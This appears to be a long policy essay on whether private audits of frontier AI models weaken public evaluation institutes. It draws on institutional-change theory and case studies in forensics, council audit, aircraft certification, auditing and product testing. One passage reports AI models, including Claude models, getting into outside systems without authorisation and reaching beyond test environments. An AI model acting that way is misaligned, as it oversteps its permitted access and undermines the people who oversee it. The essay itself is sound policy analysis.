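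Someone who supports substitution can accept that private oversight pre-empts public rules and still think it worthwhile, if the audits are good and the public can tell that they are. An opponent needs to show that at least one of those conditions fails.

### The White House Accord

The best American example so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

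- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that any problems are fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and sees that problems are fixed

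The external auditor or evaluator assesses only whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is closer to an audit than to CAISSI's evaluations. An auditor could confirm that a company's detection systems work without finding out how much its newest model helps someone planning a cyberattack. The findings go to the company's board, and none of the four promises requires anyone to publish them or send them to CAISSI.

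The companies also keep control of the testing method. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document sets out no common, government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. The companies under examination would therefore help decide what counts as safe enough, which is close to what Hadfield and Freedman warn about.

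Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. By 8 November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance, according to ABC News. A company that hired a lenient auditor, or none, would be breaking a promise without breaking the law, and outsiders might not find out.

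The Accord's broad membership closely resembles that of the voluntary programmes that worked best in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. Zuckerberg wrote that the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed themselves, and that this should increase people's confidence in the technology. He exaggerated a little, since Microsoft has an agreement with CAISSI but did not sign the Accord. Still, a voter who heard that six of the best-known AI companies had signed could easily conclude that the industry had taken charge of the problem.

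It is less clear that the Accord replaced a law, because Trump had already pushed back on calls for new AI rules. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) considers agreements in which a government offers companies favourable publicity and a little technical help if they meet certain goals. Earlier economists had treated these agreements as a cheap way to avoid inefficient regulation. In Lyon's model, governments may instead use them as weak tools when political opposition makes stronger ones impossible. On that reading, the Accord did not prevent a binding federal rule, since none was going to pass, and some private auditing is better than none.

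The companies had other reasons to act. Before the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into outside systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The signatories also wrote that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". That sentence commits them to nothing, but they would not have needed to include it if they were determined to prevent all regulation.

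### Developers and states that want public rules

OpenAI's stated positions fit poorly with the idea that AI companies support private oversight to avoid government oversight. By August 2026 it had asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, and it has backed mandatory outside audits. California passed AI legislation in the same month that Trump and the executives signed the Accord.

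Public opinion is also a problem for the pre-emption argument. Hadfield and Freedman cite a Quinnipiac survey of more than 1,500 American adults in which nearly 70 per cent said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. This suggests that most of the public does not believe companies are handling the matter adequately. But a single survey cannot show whether the Accord reduced support for regulation. A pollster would have to ask the same question before and after 29 September.

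Timing also limits the other evidence. OpenAI's request for CAISSI came before the Accord, and California's legislators must have done most of their work before it, so neither can show how people reacted to it. They do show that earlier voluntary arrangements had not removed the demand for public action. Under President Biden, leading AI companies had agreed to share details of their models with the institute and follow government guidelines on testing, and years later one of them was still asking for a stronger institute.

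*Stark Choices for Corporate Reform* (Kovvali, 2023) questions a similar argument in American corporate law. Defenders of the traditional view that companies should simply maximise shareholder returns have warned that reforms inside companies could get in the way of more effective government regulation. Kovvali objects that nobody has meaningfully analysed this supposedly stark choice, though scholars increasingly rely on it. OpenAI's conduct suggests that at least one AI developer sees no need to choose between private reform and public rules.

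OpenAI may have mixed motives. Innes and Sam mention an old idea in economics that a company may encourage tighter standards because they raise its rivals' costs. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the second of their four levels costs $1 million or more, which is a small expense for OpenAI but a much larger one for a start-up. OpenAI may still be sincere, and a mandate could be good policy even if it helped the company that asked for it. But because motives can be mixed, a developer's support for regulation is weak evidence about whether private oversight reduces support among everybody else.

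OpenAI's two requests would affect public testing differently. More money for CAISSI would let the government evaluate more models itself. Mandatory outside audits would give the law a larger role, but private firms could carry out all of them. California's decision to legislate also leaves open who will test the models, because a state can regulate AI developers without doing any testing itself.

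This is therefore strong evidence against the claim that private assurance has already replaced public regulation, but much weaker evidence against the possibility that private auditors will take over the testing, perhaps because a law requires developers to hire them. If Congress enacted the Accord's four layers as written, every covered developer would need an outside auditor, but CAISSI would have no new right to examine a model or read the auditor's report.

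## The case that public bodies are weakened gradually, without being abolished

Closing a public institute takes a decision that somebody has to defend, but weakening one may not. Suppose a government leaves its institute with the same name, mission and budget for five years. Meanwhile, the number of important models doubles, private firms hire away the best testers, and developers start sending in their models a week later than they used to. The institute may now have little effect on how companies build and release AI, yet critics may struggle to find a single day on which they should have objected.

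The theory that best describes such a process comes from political scientists who study pensions, health insurance and labour markets.

### Five kinds of gradual change

Streeck and Thelen, in the *Introduction* to their collection *Beyond Continuity* (2005), complained that scholars of rich democracies understated how much the institutions of those countries were changing. Researchers tended to treat every change as a minor adjustment that helped the existing system carry on. Streeck and Thelen instead listed five ways in which small changes can add up to a transformation:

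- In displacement, new rules or bodies take the place of old ones. This can happen slowly, as when market institutions in China and Cuba competed with state-controlled ones and more and more people went over to them.
- In layering, reformers add new rules or bodies beside the old ones. A school system that adds vouchers keeps its neighbourhood schools but may gradually undermine the way it pays for them.
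- In drift, an institution stays formally the same while its surroundings change. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party held on to power partly by failing to move parliamentary seats to the cities as the population moved there.
- In conversion, people redirect an institution to new purposes. New leaders turned the YMCA from a mainly religious organisation into a broader community one.
- In exhaustion, an institution's normal working uses up the conditions it depends on. A scheme that lets workers retire early, for example, can become so popular that too few contributors remain to pay for it.

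Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, give the examples for every mode except exhaustion, which their version omits. They also try to predict when each kind of change will occur.

### Which change to expect where

Their prediction depends on two conditions. The first is whether defenders of an institution can veto change, either because they are powerful or because a proposal needs approval from many decision-makers. The second is how much discretion people have in interpreting and enforcing the rules. For instance, a law that pays benefits to people who are "actively seeking work" leaves officials to decide what counts as seeking.

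| | Little discretion in applying the rules | Much discretion in applying the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Strong veto possibilities | Layering, typically by subversives | Drift, typically by parasitic symbionts |
| Weak veto possibilities | Displacement, typically by insurrectionaries | Conversion, typically by opportunists |

Where vetoes are strong and rules are precise, opponents cannot repeal or bend an institution. They can often still add new rules beside it, a process called layering, because the power to protect old rules does not always include the power to block new ones. Social Democrats across Europe stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but not from adding voluntary supplementary pensions, which conservatives hoped would eventually shift the balance away from the public system. Mahoney and Thelen call the typical agent of layering a subversive, someone who wants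 to replace an institution but follows its rules and hides how much change they want.

Drift is more likely where vetoes are strong and enforcement is loose. Vetoes protect an institution from abolition, but they do not ensure that anyone does the continual work of keeping it effective. Parasitic symbionts, who need the institution to survive but act against its purpose, exploit this lack of upkeep. In Kenya, confidence tricksters sold forged land documents, which worked only because people trusted the genuine ones. Politicians neglected the problem and offered to protect people's property in return for political support. By 2004 the land title system had fallen into disrepute.

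Insurrectionaries openly want to get rid of an institution, and they do best where vetoes are weak and rules are precise. They can achieve little by reinterpreting clear rules, but few people can stop them from replacing those rules altogether.

If vetoes are weak and the rules are loose, opportunists can put an institution to their own use without replacing it. They have no firm view on whether it should survive. In 1981 a Socialist government in France passed laws to strengthen trade unions within companies. Employers exploited ambiguities in the laws to promote company-level forms of worker representation that competed with the unions, and the unions ended up weaker.

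### How American social protection shrank without a repeal

Abolishing a large programme in the United States is extremely difficult because so many people can block it. Farrell (2005), in *Layering and Drift*, warned that this had made some on the left too confident about the future of Social Security, the public pension. He drew on Jacob Hacker's research on how Americans lost protection against illness and other risks even though Congress kept most of the main programmes.

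Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, defines drift as a change in a policy's operation or effect without a significant change in its structure. One of his examples begins with a minor clause in a 1974 law on workplace benefits:

1. Before the law, only the states regulated private health insurance. Insurers ran most workplace plans and spread medical costs across many employers.
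2. The clause exempted from state regulation any health plan that an employer financed directly.
3. Companies rushed to set up such plans, which let them escape regulation and stop sharing the medical costs of other firms' workers.
4. After that, they only had to prevent Congress from revising the clause. They managed this fairly easily, since they lobbied hard, the issue was complicated and American politics favours the status quo.

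Small firms could not safely insure themselves in this way, and people with chronic illnesses found it harder to get cover. The share of Americans with private health insurance fell from over 80 per cent in the 1970s to under 70 per cent by the early 1990s. Between 1979 and 1998, the share of workers with insurance from their own employer fell from 66 to 54 per cent, and among the lowest-paid fifth it fell from almost 42 to just over 26 per cent. Public programmes for the poor expanded, but not enough to make up the difference.

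President Clinton proposed wider health cover to close the gap, but conservatives, employers and insurers helped to defeat the plan. A researcher who counted only new laws would record no change. Hacker sees the defeat as an important part of the change, because opponents of a programme can let it shrink by blocking updates to it.

The public pension changed through layering. Conservatives who had failed to cut Social Security set out to build a "parallel system" of private retirement accounts beside it. Many employers had designed their own pensions to top up the public one, which gave them a stake in its success and a direct reason to defend it. Most lost that stake as they moved to investment accounts that were not tied to Social Security. The program survived, and politicians were still very reluctant to privatise it when Hacker wrote.

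### When the most demanding users leave

The economist Albert Hirschman described another way an alternative can weaken a public service. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he asked why Nigeria's state railway performed so badly despite competition from long-distance trucks, which most economists would have expected to improve it.

Hirschman argued that dissatisfied customers can put pressure on managers by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. Neither worked on the Nigerian railway. The state covered the railway's losses, so its managers had little to fear from losing customers. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained the loudest, were the first to switch to trucks. Without trucks, those customers might have pressed the government into reforming the railway.

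A private alternative gradually weakens a public service only if the service's funding doesn't depend on keeping its users and its most demanding users leave. A public evaluation institute meets the first condition, since taxpayers fund it whether or not developers like its work. The second is harder to judge, because a company that submits a model for testing is not quite a customer.

### Four routes to a weaker institute

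These mechanisms suggest four routes by which the growth of private evaluation could weaken a public institute. Each could occur without the others.

Skilled staff may leave the institute, because private evaluators want the same few specialists and can usually raise pay faster than a government department can. The institute's headcount may stay the same if it replaces them with beginners. Hirschman's argument also applies inside the institute, because experienced testers are the most likely to notice and object when its tests become too easy. But only departures to private evaluators support the claim that private assurance is responsible, since a tester who joins an AI developer could have done so even if private evaluators did not exist.

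Developers may prefer an easier evaluator. The British and American institutes test models by agreement with developers, so a developer that dislikes a demanding public test can give a private firm more time with its model and the institute less. If enough developers did this, private firms would gradually displace the institutes. The comparison with the railway is inexact here, since a shipper always wants good service, whereas a developer may not want a rigorous test. Some developers do want one, because they would rather find a flaw before their customers do. If the public tests are slow or out of date, these developers have the best reason to hire someone else, and the institute then loses the companies most likely to have pressed the government to improve it.

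Legislators may see less need to fund the institute. This differs from political pre-emption, in which voluntary oversight lowers the demand for new rules, because the public body already exists and only its budget is at stake. The institute can end up testing a smaller share of models without anyone proposing a cut. Suppose it can afford 20 thorough tests a year and developers release 20 important models, so it can test them all. If developers release 50 the next year and the budget stays the same, it can test only 40 per cent. A legislator who doesn't want to pay for the other 30 tests can say that private auditors will do them.

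Finally, the institute may lose the practice it needs to judge other people's tests. In a reform that looks sensible, a government might turn its testers into supervisors, who read private evaluators' reports and no longer work with the models themselves. They would probably supervise well for a year or two, because they would remember how to test, but their knowledge would go out of date as models and methods changed. Mahoney and Thelen repeat a colleague's comparison of subversives to "termites in the basement", whose work comes to light late and suddenly. Lost skill could similarly stay hidden until a private evaluator missed something serious.

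| Route | Observable sign | Sign against it |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff leave | Experienced testers move to private evaluators faster than the institute can hire people of similar experience | Testers move in both directions, or most of those who leave join developers or universities |
| Developers prefer an easier evaluator | Private evaluators get earlier or deeper access to new models while the institute's access shrinks | The institute keeps its access as private evaluators gain theirs, or both lose access together |
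| Legislators see less need to fund | Legislators or ministers cite private audits when they refuse the institute money to keep up with new models | Funding keeps pace with the work, or those who refuse it have other reasons, such as general spending cuts |
| The institute loses practice | It stops repeating private tests, or repeats them and misses flaws that other skilled testers find | It regularly repeats private tests and finds flaws that the private evaluators missed |

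Some of these signs are more reliable than others. Anyone can count how many experienced testers leave and, if they say so publicly, where they go. Politicians' stated reasons are weaker evidence, because a minister who only wants to save money may find it convenient to praise private auditors. The best check on an institute's skill would be to plant a weakness in a model, give the model to the institute and several private teams, and see who finds it.

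### Objections to the theory

Critics often object that the modes overlap, and they do in the theorists' own examples. Hacker describes the move to private retirement accounts as mostly conversion, because employers redesigned their pensions under fairly stable federal rules. But Congress had encouraged the move with new tax breaks, which he counts as layering. He calls the decline of private health insurance both drift and conversion.

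The definition of displacement has also shifted. *Characterising institutional change* (2011), a blog summary of the 2005 typology, explains it as the slow rise of existing but subordinate arrangements, such as economic liberalism before the 1980s. Mahoney and Thelen define it as removing old rules and introducing new ones. Under the 2005 definition, a country could undergo displacement without repealing anything.

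The theorists can reply that real reformers use several methods. In Hacker's account, opponents of the welfare state blocked updates when they could not pass laws, and layered new policies onto old ones after they won elections. Mahoney and Thelen add that their four types of agent are roles, so the same person may be a subversive in one dispute and an opportunist in another. This reply is fair if the analyst says which mode each part of a change belongs to.

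A more serious objection is that analysts often choose the mode after they know what happened. Hacker drew his own table of four modes, and Mahoney and Thelen say they adapted theirs from his later work. Both tables classify modes by roughly the same two factors: how hard it is to change the rules formally, and how much room people have to change things from within. Yet no cell contains the same mode in both tables.

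| Conditions | Hacker expects | Mahoney and Thelen expect |
|---|---|---|
| Formal change is hard, discretion is low | Drift | Layering |
| Formal change is hard, discretion is high | Conversion | Drift |
| Formal change is easier, discretion is low | Layering | Displacement |
| Formal change is easier, discretion is high | Formal revision or elimination | Conversion |

Part of the difference comes from how Hacker measures the ease of changing a policy from within. He considers the strength of its supporters as well as the discretion its rules allow. Even so, an analyst who already knows the outcome has a good chance of finding a table that predicted it. Subversives make the problem worse because they look like supporters of the institution until they act, so a lack of visible opponents does not count against the theory.

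The best protection is evidence that predates the outcome. Hacker can point to a 1983 article that argued for a parallel system of private accounts, years before such accounts held assets worth almost a third of the American economy. Mahoney and Thelen accept that their arguments can be judged only through "the analysis of concrete cases". A similar precaution for AI institutes is to decide what would count as a sign of erosion before looking at the record.

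The hardest criticism to answer is that the theory describes change without proving its cause. Capoccia (2016), in *When Do Institutions “Bite”?*, finds this school's vocabulary useful for describing how people renegotiate institutions, but its account of what institutions themselves cause less developed. Health insurance illustrates a related difficulty. Hacker himself says cover shrank mainly because medical costs rose much faster than typical wages. The politics of blocking reform explains why the government did not make up the loss, but not why the loss began. Similarly, a public AI institute might decline because a new government dislikes it or because models have become harder to test, even in a country with no private evaluators.

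Timing can rule out some rival explanations. Ato Onoma's chapter in the book that Mahoney and Thelen edited gives evidence against the view, held by many Kenyans, that the return of multiparty politics in 1991 caused the collapse of trust in land titles. Similar frauds had taken place in the 1970s, and the High Court had cancelled hundreds of titles before the government announced the political change. These dates count heavily against the popular explanation, though they do not prove Onoma's own. An argument that private evaluation weakened a public institute likewise fails if the institute began to lose staff or access before private evaluators had much to offer.

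Capoccia also argues that people who run or benefit from an institution may be able to channel, delay or prevent gradual change, especially if they control the timing of reform. In a later working paper on labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance, Galvin and Hacker argue that drift creates new interests and alliances that respond to the disruption it causes, although the disruption also limits what they can do. A public institute that visibly fell behind might therefore gain new defenders.

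### When an added layer strengthens the old institution

Layering, which means adding something to an existing institution, does not have to harm what was there before. In 1958 a British government added life peers to the House of Lords, whose membership had been hereditary. That reform and several others helped an undemocratic chamber survive and, by the 2000s, play a significant part in defending civil liberties.

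Mahoney and Thelen explain part of this with a second type of symbiont, the mutualist. Mutualists benefit from an institution they did not design and sometimes use its rules in unintended ways, but they support its purpose. German trade unions opposed the system of company-based vocational training when it began in the late nineteenth century. As more workers who had trained in the system joined the unions, the unions came to defend it, and it grew stronger because more people had a reason to keep it.

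Private groups can give a public body power that it lacked. When Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964 to deal with discrimination at work, a political compromise left the law deliberately weak. Civil rights groups wanted more enforcement than the law seemed to offer, so they worked with the commission's officials to bring cases to court, and judges interpreted the law broadly. According to research that Mahoney and Thelen cite, the result was one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. Nonprofit evaluators who want stricter testing could help a public AI institute in the same way, but a firm whose income depends on pleasing developers has less reason to do so.

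The history of American pensions suggests that private provision is likely to help a public programme when it depends on that programme. While employers designed their pensions to top up Social Security, they had a reason to want it to remain sound. They lost that reason once their plans could work without it. Similarly, private AI evaluators should tend to support a public institute if they need something from it, such as a licence, reliable test methods or classified information about threats. They have much less reason to do so if they can offer developers a complete service on their own.

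Private evaluators' dependence on the institute does not protect it unless it can enforce its standards. Suppose an evaluator advertises that it uses the institute's methods, but runs them for two days instead of two weeks. It relies on the institute's reputation, just as Kenya's fraudsters relied on people trusting land titles. If the institute can inspect the work and publicly withdraw its approval, the evaluator has to do the test properly or stop making the claim. Otherwise, each careless test reduces the trust that the institute has earned through its own work.

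## What happened in other fields when private assurance grew beside public inspection

Governments have often let private firms do work that public inspectors used to do, and in some fields enough time has passed to see what happened to the public body. The five cases below are forensic science, council accounts, aircraft design, company accounts and electrical equipment. British ministers closed the public body in the first two. In the other three, all American, a public body still oversees private work, although the aviation regulator lost track of what it was supposed to check.

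### Forensic science in England and Wales

The Forensic Science Service (FSS), a public laboratory with origins in the 1930s, did most of the forensic work for police forces in England and Wales. Its scientists examined blood, fibres, drugs and other evidence and explained in court what the results meant.

Governments exposed the Forensic Science Service (FSS) to competition in stages. An MP listed the dates in a 2012 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2012). The laboratory became an agency of the Home Office, the interior ministry, in 1991. In 1999 it became a trading fund, a public body that must cover its costs from customer fees. In 2002 the police chiefs' association stopped treating it as the preferred supplier, and in 2003 a review recommended turning it into a government-owned company. Each police force paid for its own tests and could buy them from a private laboratory instead.

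When ministers announced the closure of the Forensic Science Service (FSS) in December 2010, it still had 60 per cent of the market for work that police sent out. The Home Office's *The Forensic Science Service* (2011), a reply to a critical report by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, defended the decision. Competition had made forensic work faster and cheaper, but the FSS still had the high costs of a former government agency and had lost market share in every tender. It was losing about £2 million a month and would have run out of money in early 2011.

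The MPs on the committee objected that the average monthly loss over the past year was lower, and that the £2 million figure ignored savings expected from a reorganisation. They also warned that private firms might stop doing complex work that required interpretation, because it was unprofitable under the existing contracts, and that the police, the laboratories' main customers, were becoming their competitors by doing more tests themselves. The Home Office answered that this in-house work had had very little effect on the market.

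The FSS closed in March 2012. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported in *The Home Office’s oversight of forensic services* (2014) that the external market had shrunk from £104 million in 2012–13 to an estimated £81 million in 2014–15. Over the same period, police spending on in-house work rose from £113 million to an estimated £122 million. Even if every extra pound spent in-house had replaced a pound spent outside, that would explain only £9 million of the £23 million fall. Police budgets and recorded crime were also falling, and officers were ordering fewer tests for each case. But the in-house figures may understate the shift, because police laboratories could use police buildings without paying rent.

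Nobody in government could say precisely what was happening in forensic science. The Home Office collected detailed data only on work that police forces bought through its national contract, which they didn't have to use. The Forensic Science Regulator set quality standards but had no legal power to enforce them.

Private laboratories then began to fail. The same Commons committee reported in 2018 that two small firms had closed in 2017 and that a large one, Key Forensic Services, had nearly collapsed a few months later. Police had to pay to keep Key running for three months while it finished its outstanding work.

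The case of Randox Testing Services was more serious. Investigators suspected that staff had manipulated toxicology results, and the regulator said 10,000 criminal cases could be affected. Some samples could not be retested because traces of cannabis in blood degrade quickly. Randox held the appropriate accreditation, but the usual quality checks had not revealed the malpractice. Afterwards, UKAS, the national accreditation service, planned to make its inspections less predictable and to trace more results back to the raw data.

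Large private laboratories told the regulator that accreditation added 15 to 20 per cent to their costs, and that they were losing contracts to cheaper firms that had not invested in it. Only 17 of 46 police laboratories had any accreditation for digital forensics by the October 2017 deadline. The regulator therefore depended on standards that laboratories could put off meeting, even though careful firms had paid to meet them.

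In February 2026 a House of Lords committee reported that one company, Eurofins, did more than 80 per cent of external forensic work. The committee's announcement, which WiredGov reprinted as *Collapsing forensic science system is a national scandal in the making*, warned that the regulator might be unwilling to punish a firm the courts could not do without. The regulator now has legal powers but only 14 staff, according to the barrister James Miller. The committee also found that skills such as fibre analysis were at severe risk because police no longer bought enough of it to keep specialists employed, much as the MPs had feared in 2011.

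The government now plans to provide forensic science nationally again. Miller (2026), in *Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice*, notes that the new National Forensic Service will not take full effect until 2034, 22 years after the FSS closed.

Angela Gallop, a forensic scientist who has founded private forensic companies, told the Lords committee that the 2000s were the best time for the field. Competition cut costs and cleared backlogs, and private scientists helped to solve the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager killed in London in 1993, when a search for textile fibres led them to blood that others had missed. She blamed the later decline on how governments ran and funded the system rather than on the market (House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, *Forensic science*, 2025). The Home Office's *Forensics Review* (2019) also credited commercial laboratories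 with faster and cheaper work.

Gallop's account is plausible, but during the decade she praises, the FSS still did most of the external work. Private firms could innovate while a large public laboratory maintained the unprofitable skills and the capacity for routine cases. Her evidence supports private competition beside a public body better than it supports closing that body. It doesn't show how much damage the closure did, because the police budget cuts came at almost the same time.

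### Council accounts in England

The Audit Commission appointed auditors to check English councils' accounts. Its own staff did most of the audits and private firms did the rest, until it contracted out all the audits in 2012. The Commission also inspected how well councils ran their services, which made it unpopular with ministers. Civil Service World's *MHCLG 'needs new regulator' to oversee council audit work* quotes one minister, Brandon Lewis, accusing it of "regulating, micromanaging, and inspecting" instead of just auditing.

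Parliament passed a law in 2014 to abolish the Commission, which closed the next year. Councils still had to have their accounts audited and still paid for it, but they no longer had the public body that appointed the auditors, knew the whole market and could compare one council with another. The UK government's *Results of independent review into quality of council audits published* gives the expected saving from abolition as £1.2 billion over ten years.

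Although each council could now choose its own auditor, 98 per cent of the main local authorities left the choice to Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), a company that hires audit firms on their behalf. English councils therefore largely avoided the familiar problem of clients picking lenient auditors, but their audits were late.

| Accounts for | Audits finished on time | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
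| 2018–19 | More than 200 of 487 delayed | 31 July 2019 |
| 2020–21 | 9 per cent | 30 September 2021 |
| 2021–22 | 12 per cent | 30 November 2022 |
| 2022–23 | 5 of 467, about 1 per cent | 30 September 2023 |

The figures for 2018–19 come from the UK government, those for the next two listed years from the National Audit Office's *Progress update* (2023), and those for 2022–23 from Local Government Lawyer's *Extraordinary intervention “urgently required”*. Overdue audits had reached 918 by autumn 2023. A council's lenders and voters could go years without an independent check on its finances.

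The delays in 2018–19 led ministers to ask Sir Tony Redmond, a former president of the public accountants' institute, to review the system. According to the UK government's summary of his work, he found in 2020 that audit fees had fallen by 40 per cent for councils but risen by 20 per cent for central government and the largest listed companies. Firms had little reason to keep staff who specialised in badly paid council audits. Redmond also found that no single body was in charge. Grant Thornton's *Local Government audit and financial reporting* (2020), a presentation by one of the audit firms, highlights his concern about a "lack of coherence".

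Redmond proposed a new regulator that would cost about £5 million a year, but ministers were slow to repair the system. In June 2023, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the responsible department still had no plan to reduce the backlog, according to the UK government's reply.

The government eventually set legal "backstop" dates by which auditors had to give an opinion, whether or not they had finished. An auditor who runs out of time issues a disclaimed opinion, which means readers can't rely on the audit. This reduces the recorded backlog, but nobody has checked the missing years. A minister told MPs in October 2025 that problems in local audit had led to a disclaimed opinion on the accounts of the whole government two years running, according to Parallel Parliament's *English Devolution and Community Empowerment Bill (Eleventh sitting) Debate* (2025).

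The position has since improved somewhat. In March 2026 about 44 per cent of bodies had received an unmodified opinion, the normal clean result, and 33 bodies had missed the latest backstop (ministerial statement, Parallel Parliament, 2026). The English Devolution and Community Empowerment Act 2026, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026 (Poole and De Nictolis, 2026), sets up a Local Audit Office to oversee and coordinate local audit (PSAA, *English Devolution Bill receives Royal Assent*, 2026).

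The Commission's closure probably did not cause all of this. All auditors faced stricter quality demands after corporate scandals in the late 2010s, and the pandemic disrupted their work. The fall in fees began with the Commission's own outsourcing. But the closure removed the body that could have noticed the shortage of auditors early, and the 2012 outsourcing had already removed the public auditors who could have filled it.

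### Aircraft certification in the United States

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of any new type of airliner before it can carry passengers in the United States. Federal law has long let the agency delegate parts of the checking to qualified private people, many of them engineers employed and paid by the manufacturer. The FAA itself gets most of its money from taxes, many of them on air travel.

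Until 2005, the FAA appointed individual engineers who reported to it even though Boeing or another company employed them. It then began authorising a whole unit within a company, and the company's managers chose and supervised the unit's members. By the late 2010s, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had a few dozen.

Delegation had a practical justification. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. In October 2018 Congress had passed a law encouraging the agency to delegate still more.

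Later that month a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both accidents, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not know how far it had changed.

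An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's certification work independently. The panel also saw signs that Boeing's managers put undue pressure on employees who were meant to act for the regulator. A US House committee reached similar conclusions in 2020, citing a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of respondents had perceived such pressure.

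Congress passed a reform in December 2020 that kept delegation but tightened it. The FAA now approves each member of a large manufacturer's unit, and a supervisor who interferes with their work breaks the law. Before delegating checks on a critical design feature, the agency must review the company's assumptions about how pilots will respond to it. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS malfunction and react within seconds.

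The FAA could also take work back, because it had kept its legal authority. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. It began to return part of this work in September 2025. In January 2024, while the FAA was still issuing these certificates itself, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because of a fault in manufacturing, not design. The 2020 law had restored some control over delegated design work, but the FAA had still overlooked weaknesses in Boeing's factories.

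### Company accounts in the United States

American securities law has required listed companies to publish independently audited accounts since the 1930s. Congress considered using government auditors but left the work to private accountants, whom the companies pay. For decades the profession also supervised itself, with large firms reviewing each other's work.

This system failed publicly when the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to challenge properly. Andersen also earned large consulting fees from Enron. Another Andersen client, the telephone company WorldCom, turned out to have misstated its accounts by billions of dollars. In July 2002 Congress created the PCAOB, which oversees auditors and is the model for the AI body that Brundage and colleagues propose.

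The PCAOB is formally a nonprofit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, appoints its board and approves its rules and budget. Every firm that audits a listed company must register with it. Its inspectors examine the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. They read the auditor's working papers instead of repeating the audit. Listed companies must pay a fee that funds much of the PCAOB's budget, so no company or auditor can reduce that budget by going elsewhere.

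More than 20 years after the original scandal, access to working papers still lets the inspectors find many deficient audits. In 46 per cent of the audits they examined in 2023, and 39 per cent in 2024, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence for at least part of their opinion. The rate across all audits is lower, because inspectors often pick risky ones.

KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, also hired staff from the PCAOB and used confidential information about which of its audits the inspectors planned to examine. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty over this and other misconduct. Staff who move to private firms can therefore weaken a public overseer even if it quickly replaces them.

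The PCAOB's compulsory fee protected it from the firms it inspected, but not from politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board, moved its duties into the SEC and ended the fee. Supporters argued that the two bodies duplicated each other's work, while opponents feared that the SEC would lose experienced inspectors. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, and Congress passed the bill without it. That summer the SEC's chairman also asked the PCAOB's chair to resign, and she did.

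### Electrical equipment in American workplaces

American employers may use many kinds of electrical equipment only if a recognised laboratory has approved them. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, recognises these laboratories but does not test the products itself. The oldest, Underwriters Laboratories, began in 1894 and had close ties to fire insurers. OSHA's early rules relied on two named laboratories, of which Underwriters Laboratories was one. In 1988 the agency opened recognition to any laboratory that met its requirements.

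The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, and OSHA limits the resulting conflict of interest. A laboratory must be independent of the manufacturers and users of the products it tests, follow published test standards, and inspect the factories that make approved products, in case a later batch differs from the tested sample. OSHA audits the laboratories and can withdraw its recognition.

In this arrangement the public body never had much testing capacity to lose. In 2010 OSHA also declined to go further and let manufacturers vouch for their own products, an idea the European Commission had asked it to consider.

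The programme has weaknesses. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that OSHA took about two years on average to decide on applications from new laboratories. It is also hard to prove that the programme prevents accidents, since workers would use most of the same equipment safely without it. Still, it has lasted almost four decades without a crisis like those in English forensics or council audit.

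Product safety testing suits private testers. A laboratory can overload a power tool and measure how hot its casing gets, and a second laboratory can repeat the test. The standards change slowly, and a manufacturer gives away few secrets by sending in a tool that anyone can buy.

### What separates the stable cases from the others

| Field | Who pays the private provider | Legal duty | Public capacity | What followed |
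|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic science | Police forces | None to use the public laboratory | Closed in 2012 | Failed suppliers, lost skills and a near-monopoly |
| Council accounts | Councils, mostly through a joint appointing company | To have an audit, but after 2015 not from a public appointee | Closed in 2015 | A large backlog and a new public office |
| Aircraft design | The manufacturer, which employs the checkers | To obtain FAA approval | Survived, but too small and poorly informed | Two crashes, then tighter control |
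| Company accounts | The audited company | For auditors to register with the PCAOB and accept inspection | Created in 2002 | Many audit faults still found, and an attempt at abolition |
| Electrical equipment | The manufacturer | For employers to use approved products | Recognises and audits laboratories but does not test products | Stable, with slow approvals |

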